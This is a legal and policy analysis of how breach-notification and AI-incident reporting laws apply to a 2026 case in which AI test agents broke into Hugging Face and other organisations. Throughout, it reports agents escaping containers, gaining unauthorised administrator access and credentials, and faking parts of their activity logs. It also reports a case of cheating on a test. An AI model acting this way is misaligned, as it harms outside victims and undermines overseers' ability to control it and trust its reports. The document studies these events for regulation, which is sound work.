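Every American state has its own breach-notification law. California's law, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, applies to businesses that own or license computerised personal information about Californians. Since 1 January 2026, these businesses have had to tell the people affected within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach or being told of it. They may take longer if the police need them to, or if they are still working out the extent of the breach and restoring the system. A business that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days.

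The law covers far less information than the GDPR. It applies to a person's name combined with a listed item, such as a social security number, medical information or a payment card number with its security code. It also covers a username or email address combined with a password or security answer that gives access to an online account. The data must generally be unencrypted, and an unauthorised person must have acquired it or probably acquired it.

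If an agent copied 10,000 email addresses without passwords, California law would therefore not require notice. Under the GDPR, the same theft would be a personal data breach, and the company would have to report it unless harm was unlikely.

One provision in the Californian statute comes closer to covering the intruder, but probably still does not. A business that "maintains" personal information it does not own must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. This most obviously applies to payroll firms and cloud hosts. A developer whose logs contain a stolen customer table also maintains information it does not own, so a claimant could argue that it must notify the company the table came from. But the statute defines a breach as the unauthorised acquisition of data that the business itself maintained, and only the victim was maintaining the data when it was stolen.

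The statute also exempts data that an "agent" of the business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes. This exemption would not help OpenAI or Anthropic, because "agent" here means someone acting for the business that holds the data.

### When stolen code and keys trigger nothing

At Hugging Face, the agents obtained administrator-level access to at least one cluster of machines, credentials for internal services and four private code repositories. None of this necessarily triggers the GDPR or California's law. Source code is not normally information about a person, and neither is a service credential, which identifies a machine or program.

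Code repositories usually record the names and email addresses of the programmers who made each change. These are personal data under the GDPR, though their theft would seldom put anyone at much risk. A user's access token is probably also personal data, because it belongs to an identifiable account. Tokens are harder to classify under California law. A token opens an account much as a password does, but the statute mentions only passwords and security answers.

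How an intruder used the keys matters more. Cloud storage may contain a lot of personal data, even though the credential that opens it is not personal data. The platform has to check its access records to see whether the intruder opened anything in the storage. If the records are incomplete, it still has to decide whether it reasonably believes that someone took personal information.

At Hugging Face, the agents read search-query data that the company called operational metadata. If each query was linked to an account or an internet address, the data would probably be personal data under the GDPR, but almost certainly not personal information under California's breach law.

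Neither law would therefore require notice if an intruder gained the power to alter models that millions of people download, but both would if someone stole 20 patients' records. This is because these laws are meant to help people protect themselves when someone has taken their information. Laws on the security of services and products are better suited to the danger at a hub.

### Security laws that do not depend on personal data

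The EU's NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. According to HSF Kramer, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Member states had to apply the directive from October 2024, though several missed the date.

A hub that hosts applications and rents out computing power could count as a cloud provider under NIS2. The European Commission's detailed rules for these providers treat the theft of trade secrets as a significant incident, along with any apparently malicious intrusion that could severely disrupt the service. The copying of Hugging Face's source code might therefore be reportable even if the GDPR required no notification. This would hold even though the intrusion later turned out to be a test, because Hugging Face reasonably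 suspected a criminal at the time.

The United States has no equivalent in force yet. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies need not report until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes its rule. CISA sent the final version for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

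CISA's 2024 proposal would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. They would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The proposal exempts intrusions carried out in good faith at the system owner's request. This exemption would cover tests by someone a company hires to check its defences, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face did not request it.

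Under CIRCIA, an operator might have to report an attack by its own agents on its own network. OpenAI's agents took over parts of the company's research network and could read hundreds of its stored secrets. If the rule had been in force and had covered OpenAI, the company might have had to report this to CISA. But the report would have concerned OpenAI's own network and would not have gone to Hugging Face.

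Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a separate duty to investors. They must disclose a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. They may not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that CIRCIA will not replace this duty.

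The SEC's definition includes incidents "conducted through" a company's information systems, which seems to describe an operator whose agents attack from its network. But the incident must also endanger the company's own systems or the information in them. A listed developer would therefore not have to disclose an incident under this rule if it endangered only an outsider. The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, so a listed customer of a hub may have to consider whether a breach there is material to its own investors. Hugging Face had no duty to disclose under this rule in July because it was privately owned.

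Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must give a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, and must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

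In a repeat of the July incident, this duty would fall on JFrog as the maker of Artifactory. JFrog might dispute that the duty applied, because the Act refers to exploitation by a "malicious actor" without the system owner's permission, and excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. OpenAI owned the server and had set its agents hacking tasks, but it had not allowed them to take over the server. JFrog would still be wise to report the flaw the agents used to get out and attack other organisations, because other Artifactory users would need the warning whether or not the agents counted as malicious.

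| Law | Who must report | First deadline | Would stolen code or service keys be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controller of the personal data | 72 hours from awareness | No, unless they contain or expose personal data |
| California's breach law | Business that owns or licenses the information | 30 days from discovery or notification | No, unless they expose listed personal information |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a covered sector | 24 hours from awareness | Possibly, if they include trade secrets or threaten serious disruption |
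| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Organisation in a covered sector | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Possibly, if the incident is substantial |
| SEC rule | Listed company | Four business days from deciding it is material | Yes, if investors would consider it important |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of the product | 24 hours from awareness | Possibly, if the theft endangers the product |

One intrusion can trigger several of these reporting deadlines. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a single EU platform for filing one report under several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act (LexBlog, 2025). The member states would prefer a national entry point in each country, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Either version would save the victim some paperwork but add no duty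 for the organisation that caused the breach.

### A hub that cannot identify its intruder

Suppose a hub has users in Europe and California and counts as a cloud provider under NIS2. On a Saturday, an intruder reads some of the hub's account records and copies a university's private dataset containing the names and medical details of 2,000 research volunteers. This example is invented, but its dates roughly follow the pattern of the July case.

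| Time | What the hub knows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, day 1 | Nothing | No deadline runs |
| Monday, day 3, 09:00 | Someone is running commands on its production servers | The 24-hour NIS2 period starts, and the hub checks whether personal data is involved |
| Tuesday, day 4, 09:00 | It cannot identify the intruder | The NIS2 early warning is due |
| Tuesday, day 4, 15:00 | The intruder read account records and copied the dataset | The hub's 72 hours under the GDPR start for the account records, and it tells the university about the dataset |
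| Thursday, day 6, 09:00 | The intruder is still unknown | The fuller NIS2 notification is due |
| Friday, day 7, 15:00 | The intruder is still unknown | The GDPR notifications from the hub and the university are due |
| Monday, day 10 | A developer admits that the intruder was its agent | The hub and the university reassess the risk and update their reports |
| Thursday, day 34 | Most of the facts | The Californian deadline for telling affected people expires |

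The hub becomes aware of the security incident on Monday, but of the personal data breach only on Tuesday afternoon, when it learns from the logs what the intruder opened. If it found clear signs on Monday that records had been copied and put off examining those signs, a regulator could reasonably date its awareness from Monday. The university becomes aware when the hub tells it, so any delay by the hub postpones both the university's deadline and the volunteers' chance to protect themselves.

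Every deadline except the last expires or starts before the hub learns who the intruder was. In *The five-day gap*, Cameron argues that victims may therefore have to make legally important decisions before they have the facts, and that many of these decisions depend on whether the intruder was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. The intruder's identity matters for insurance and for any referral to the police. It matters less for breach notification than Cameron suggests, because the duty arises from what the intruder reached. Identity affects only the estimate of risk, and a cautious hub will assume that a stranger who steals medical details may misuse them.

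The developer's admission on day 10 lowers the risk. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a breach may be less serious if the data went to a recipient whom the controller can trust to return or delete it. But the hub must also consider where the agent put the data. OpenAI's agents left stolen files in public repositories, where HiddenLayer's automatic monitoring collected hundreds of them. In a case like that, the developer could delete its own copies and still be unable to promise that nobody else had any.

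The university will probably have to tell the volunteers even after the admission, since medical details may have spread beyond the developer. If it has already told them, it should send a correction. The original notice was still right given the facts available at the time.

### A developer that finds the theft in its own logs

In a second invented case, based on Anthropic's, an AI agent being tested copies 400 rows from a European company's database. The rows contain email addresses and private chat messages, and the company does not notice the copying.

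| Time | What happens | Who is aware of the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The agent copies the rows, and the developer's logs record it | Nobody |
| Thursday, day 95 | The developer starts searching its old logs | Nobody |
| Friday, day 96 | Its staff find the rows and identify the company | The developer |
| Monday, day 99 | The developer sends the company extracts from the logs | Both, and the company's 72 hours under the GDPR start |
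| Thursday, day 102 | The company's GDPR notification is due | Both |
| Wednesday, day 129 | Thirty days have passed since the company heard | Both, but California requires notice only if the rows include listed information |

The company becomes aware on day 99, or soon afterwards if it needs to check that the extracts are genuine. The European Data Protection Board gives a similar example, in which an outsider receives a customer's data by mistake and shows the company evidence of this. The company cannot then claim to be unaware. In the day 99 case, the company might still have to explain to the regulator why it missed the intrusion for three months.

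The developer never faces a breach-notification deadline. If the developer had kept the discovery to itself until day 200, the company's 72-hour deadline would have started running only then. People whose private messages had been copied could not have taken precautions before then, yet it is not clear that anyone would have broken a notification law.

#### Whether the developer becomes a controller

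The developer has stored personal data since day 1, and storing counts as processing under the GDPR. It is a controller only if it decided why and how to process the data. It could argue that it decided neither, because it did not know the rows existed and had never wanted real people's messages.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Google in *Google Spain* (2014). Google's software collected web pages automatically, without distinguishing personal data from anything else. The Court held that Google was still a controller, because it determined the purposes and means of its search engine. A developer likewise decides to run a test, gives the agent its tools and keeps the logs. But unlike Google, which meant to collect other people's pages, the developer intended its agent to work only on fictional data.

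From day 96 the developer's position is much weaker, because its staff know what the rows are and decide whether to keep, study or delete them. Those are a controller's decisions, so the developer would need a lawful reason for holding the data. Article 14 would also normally require it to tell the people concerned, within a month at most, that it holds their information and where it came from.

This would be an indirect way of requiring notice, and it would reach the 400 users but not necessarily the company. There is an exception for disproportionate effort, but a developer that already has everyone's email address could hardly rely on it. The larger obstacle is that the GDPR applies to an organisation outside the EU only in certain circumstances, such as when it offers services to people in the EU and the processing relates to those services. A test in an American laboratory may not qualify,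 even if the developer sells its chatbot in Europe.

#### Whether it may keep the logs

The logs may be the only complete record of the intrusion. Lowenstein Sandler warns that such records are of little use if nobody reads them. Destroying them would be worse, because an American company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, even if the person it concerns asks them to delete it.

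That permission covers only what is needed for the claims. The developer should move the rows out of its ordinary research logs, restrict access to a few investigators and keep them out of any training data. It should give the company a copy of the records about the company's systems. It could then replace the messages in its working copy with a description and keep the original sealed until the claims are settled or the deadline for bringing them has passed.

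Delangue wanted OpenAI to publish the complete attack logs, as Bada (2026) reported in *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome*. The logs would help outsiders check OpenAI's account, but might contain customers' data and working credentials. Anthropic at first published only one lightly redacted transcript, saying it had to protect the affected organisations. Sharing the relevant logs privately with each victim and publishing a redacted version would meet most of the need for transparency.

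### What a hub owes its customers by contract

Contracts can fill some of the gaps in the statutes. The GDPR requires a controller to have a written contract with its processor that obliges the processor to help with breaches. Business customers often negotiate a fixed deadline, such as 24 or 48 hours, in place of the GDPR's "without undue delay". They can also ask for notice when someone steals source code, model weights or keys, even if no personal data is involved.

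People with free accounts usually have only the platform's standard terms, which they cannot negotiate. If an unreleased model containing no personal data is stolen from a researcher's private repository, the researcher might therefore have no right to be told.

A hub cannot report facts it does not have, even if a contract requires it to. Cameron compares the Hugging Face case with the 2023 attack on CTS, a company that provided computer services to many British law firms. Reports at the time estimated that between 80 and 200 firms were affected. The firms had their own duties to regulators and clients, but CTS had not yet established what the intruder had taken. In the Hugging Face case, in July 2026, the missing facts were held outside the hub, by a developer that did not yet know it had them.

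### What the companies and regulators did

In its first notice, Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties "as required" but did not mention data protection regulators. In an earlier breach, in 2024, intruders may have accessed secrets that users had stored in their Spaces. The company reported that breach to the regulators and notified affected members, according to *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024). It may have done the same in 2026 without announcing it, or concluded that the risk to people was too low to require a report.

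Both Hugging Face and OpenAI corrected their accounts as they learned more. Dubach defends this practice as long as each correction is dated, because dated corrections preserve a record of what a company knew at each stage. They would also help a regulator decide when the company became aware of the breach.

Anthropic sent notices three days after identifying its first break-ins, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. Both roughly met the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for controllers, although no notification law clearly required either company to tell the victims. Anthropic also told PyPI's operators and gave them technical details of the malicious package.

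When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders cannot check whether there were other cases. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar complained that the company had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year, or whether it had told the public, any affected party or any government body about those events.

Data protection regulators have said little in public. On 3 August, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office told Reuters that it knew of the incidents and was "monitoring developments closely", but it did not announce an investigation. EU officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the EU's AI Office later asked both companies for details, but under the separate rules for AI developers.

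### A duty on operators to tell their victims

Existing law may require some operators to give notice. American courts can require someone whose conduct has created a continuing danger, even innocently, to take reasonable care to prevent further harm. For example, a driver whose load falls onto a road may have to warn other drivers. Stolen credentials that still work are also a continuing danger, but courts have developed this duty mainly for physical harm.

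Lowenstein Sandler recommends contractual notice, which would help a company whose supplier caused the incident. The organisations that Claude entered had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular about the tests, so they could not have asked for such a term. A developer and its evaluator could still agree to notify any outsider whose systems their agents reach, and give that outsider a right to enforce the agreement.

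Legislators could go further and require whoever causes a breach to give notice of it, as some laws outside computing do for other kinds of harm. In California, a driver who hits a parked car must find the owner or leave a note. Under US federal law, anyone in charge of a ship or facility that spills oil into American waters must report it immediately. Both rules put the duty on the party that caused the harm because it is often the first to know.

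A similar law for agents could require an operator to notify a system's owner within, say, 72 hours of having good reason to believe that the operator's agent entered the system without permission. If the agent used someone's account, the operator would also have to notify the account holder, through the platform if necessary. The notice would give the times of entry, the credentials used, any data copied or changed, and where copies might remain. The duty would apply whether or not the data was personal.

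Companies might object that this would force them to confess to a crime or supply evidence for a lawsuit. In the United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects individuals but not companies. Legislators could protect employees as the oil-spill law does, by preventing prosecutors from using a report against the person who makes it. The objection about lawsuits is weaker, because a victim can hardly bring a justified claim if the only party that knows about the harm may keep it secret.

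A duty to notify could also produce too many notices. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 addresses but got into only one system. Warning every owner would waste the recipients' time and might teach them to ignore such messages. The duty should therefore apply only when an agent enters a system, uses someone else's credentials or runs code on an outsider's machine. Even then, some owners will be hard to find, and a stranger's message about a break-in looks like a scam. Three days after sending its first notices, Anthropic had still not reached one of the three organisations it was trying to notify. A government cybersecurity agency could help by confirming that a notice is genuine and passing it on.

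The law would cover security researchers whenever a scanning tool strayed outside an agreed test, which might worry them. But sending a short private notice is a small burden compared with the harm of leaving a victim unaware. Early notice could be riskier if it revealed a flaw that the vendor had not yet fixed. The operator could deal with this by telling the victim what its agent had reached and sending the technical details of the flaw only to the vendor.

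The most serious objection to a duty that starts only on discovery is that it would favour operators that don't read their logs, as the Computer Misuse Act does. American health-privacy rules address this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Under such a test, Anthropic's deadline for reporting the January break-in might have expired months before its staff found the transcript in August.

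## Laws that require AI developers to report incidents

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain dangerous incidents to the authorities. After one developer's agents spent days inside another company's servers, California officials concluded that their state's law did not apply, and New York's had not yet taken effect. Whether EU law applies depends partly on whether it covers unreleased models.

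### California's four kinds of incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

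The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the Hugging Face intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | No, because the damage was far too small |
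| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but the $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face reportedly demanded is a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

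Oddly, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report the theft of its most capable model's weights unless the theft led to injury or a catastrophe.

Deception is the only category that does not require harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigators said OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but this exclusion probably does not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception.

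It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could say that its agents were only trying to pass a test and came nowhere near causing deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A regulator could reply that the agents autonomously carried out a cyberattack and gained administrator-level access at a platform that supplies models to millions of people. The regulator's argument seems somewhat stronger, because this category covers evidence of danger even if catastrophic harm has not occurred.

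SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models, so the prototype is not exempt just because OpenAI never released it. Each incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### Why Cal OES said the intrusion did not qualify

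On 10 August, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, whether the agency had received any reports. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

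Snow did not say which requirement was missing. Cal OES had probably looked for physical injury or enormous damage. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), the hearing's background paper, summarises SB 53 as a duty to report incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception. Snow also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, so Cal OES may not have known about the faked logs.

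OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 20 July and would have had until 4 August to report it if it had qualified. It told the public on 21 July, so a report to Cal OES might have added little. SB 53 requires only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged at the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

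The public would not have seen the report either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. Officials may still share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary of the reports that does not identify the companies. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself.

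Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the failure was, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore have violated the law in July even if it had no incident to report.

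### Whether the threshold is too high

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that SB 53 leaves "gaping holes" in what the state can learn. Snow confirmed that everything the state knew about the summer's incidents came from voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked in July because OpenAI chose to publish, but according to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

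Voluntary statements can also be ambiguous. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber policy at Anthropic, told the hearing that "no customer data was affected" in the company's incidents. Guru may have meant Anthropic's own customers, because the company had already disclosed that Claude had reached another organisation's live data. A standard written form would have required Anthropic to specify whose data it meant.

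Legislators had considered a lower threshold. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment that narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

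A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An agency that receives many minor reports might overlook a serious one, but the number of incidents so far looks manageable. METR's May report covered 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and California's attorney general has since counted 80 known incidents.

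A better argument for keeping the threshold is that death, injury and financial loss are easier to establish than loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the term has both technical and legal meanings. In Lindsay's view, relevant factors include whether the model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. A company could use these factors to argue that an agent cheating on its assigned test was never out of control. Legislators could avoid this dispute by requiring a report whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, because investigators can check the logs for unauthorised access.

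SB 53's computing threshold creates another gap, because the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Guru said one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model and asked whether the law should cover such models.

SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident". The legislature would have to reconsider that definition separately, although Newsom's office defended the Act as a law designed to be updated.

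### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report when a frontier model acted autonomously without a user's request, or when important controls failed, if the incident provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording closely resembled SB 1047's and would have fitted the Hugging Face intrusion fairly well.

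Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, who amended it in early 2026. The amended Act largely adopts California's definitions, including its four kinds of critical safety incident. A similar intrusion in 2027 would therefore raise the same question about deception as under California's law.

The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Reports will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the Act had applied in July, OpenAI's deadline would have been about 23 July.

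### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, including American ones. It imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

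A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes at least one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly fit this list. Even if the hub counted as critical infrastructure, it rebuilt its machines, so the disruption was hardly irreversible. A regulator might call the damage serious harm to property. It could also argue that the intrusion infringed fundamental rights, which include data protection, but it would need evidence that the agents took more personal data than the companies reported.

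Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to explain how providers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The code sets the following deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
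| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | Five days |
| Death | Ten days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also calls for a root-cause analysis, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI's first report on Hugging Face would have been due on 25 July. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office appears to have said publicly whether the company filed one.

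#### Whether an unreleased model counts

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. OpenAI therefore has a good argument that its research prototype was exempt.

The exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition, though a regulator might argue that the test became a real-world test when the agents reached the internet.

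The Commission's 2025 guidelines support a stronger objection. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and later versions that the same provider builds from that run count as the same model. If OpenAI built the prototype from the same run as a product it sells in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the Act covers both.

The AI Office has a way to apply the Act without relying on the prototype, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, was also involved. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a separate version with the safeguards off, but that seems weak because the tested version had the same underlying abilities as the public one.

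The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it against providers until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI discovered the intrusion. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details. As far as public reports show, it has not said whether either company broke the Act.

### One intrusion under the three laws

The reporting dates in this table assume that OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement on 20 July and that the intrusion was reportable.

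| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026? | Yes | No | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it |
| Who receives the report? | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Report due by | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Covers an internal prototype? | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Would the intrusion count? | Cal OES thought not, but the deception category is arguable | As in California | Doubtful under the Act's own list; probably under the code, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |
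| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A company that reported the same event under all three laws would have to send three reports to three bodies, none of which would have to inform Hugging Face.

### California's plans to change SB 53

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to California's AI laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas they had to consider, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack".

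The experts' recommendations came out in mid-November. They would require developers to report more kinds of incident and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know of incidents that a company has not disclosed. The wider definition would have mattered more than the shorter deadline in OpenAI's case, because the company told the public within 48 hours of discovering the incident.

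The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December.

Newsom has signed two related bills into law. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Auditors could uncover incidents that a developer has missed, but neither law changes what SB 53 requires developers to report.

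### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion and then subpoenaed OpenAI. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), Bonta says developers have a legal duty not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and that it violated the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Unlike the nonprofits suing under the same law, Bonta does not have to show a loss of money or property. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

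News reports of the suit do not mention a claim for failing to report under SB 53. The penalty is modest, so Bonta may have had little reason to bring one. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. The complaint says the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. A broader reporting duty might have given the state some of that information without a lawsuit.

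### Federal proposals

Federal legislation has made the least progress, and no federal law yet requires AI companies to report incidents like these. In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local that a federal AI safety institute should regulate reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that he blames for the OpenAI incident.

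President Trump has resisted new rules. In late September, he and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord does not replace a legal duty to report.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still demand information under its existing powers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the FTC is investigating the dangers that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs may pose to consumers. If Congress or a federal agency creates a reporting rule that is at least as strict as SB 53's, Cal OES can let developers follow the federal rule instead.

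### Independent investigations

A report to the authorities may not explain why an incident happened. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR said independent researchers should lead or at least review these investigations, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

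METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a shorter one first to establish the basic facts.

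The summer's outside investigation of OpenAI had a much narrower remit. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI praised the researchers' work but told Mission Local that it hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures". METR's proposal mostly concerns the behaviour of models, so it would not cover these failures unless investigators also examined managers' decisions, such as restarting the tests on 7 July.

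Air-accident investigation offers a fuller model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine and can compel companies to produce evidence. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff, but the board writes the conclusions. Its purpose is to prevent future accidents. Claimants can use the underlying facts in a lawsuit for damages but not the board's conclusions about the cause, which makes companies more willing to be candid.

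Airlines must also notify the board immediately of certain dangerous failures, such as a fire in flight, even when nobody is hurt. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion would have been reportable even without an injury or a billion-dollar loss.

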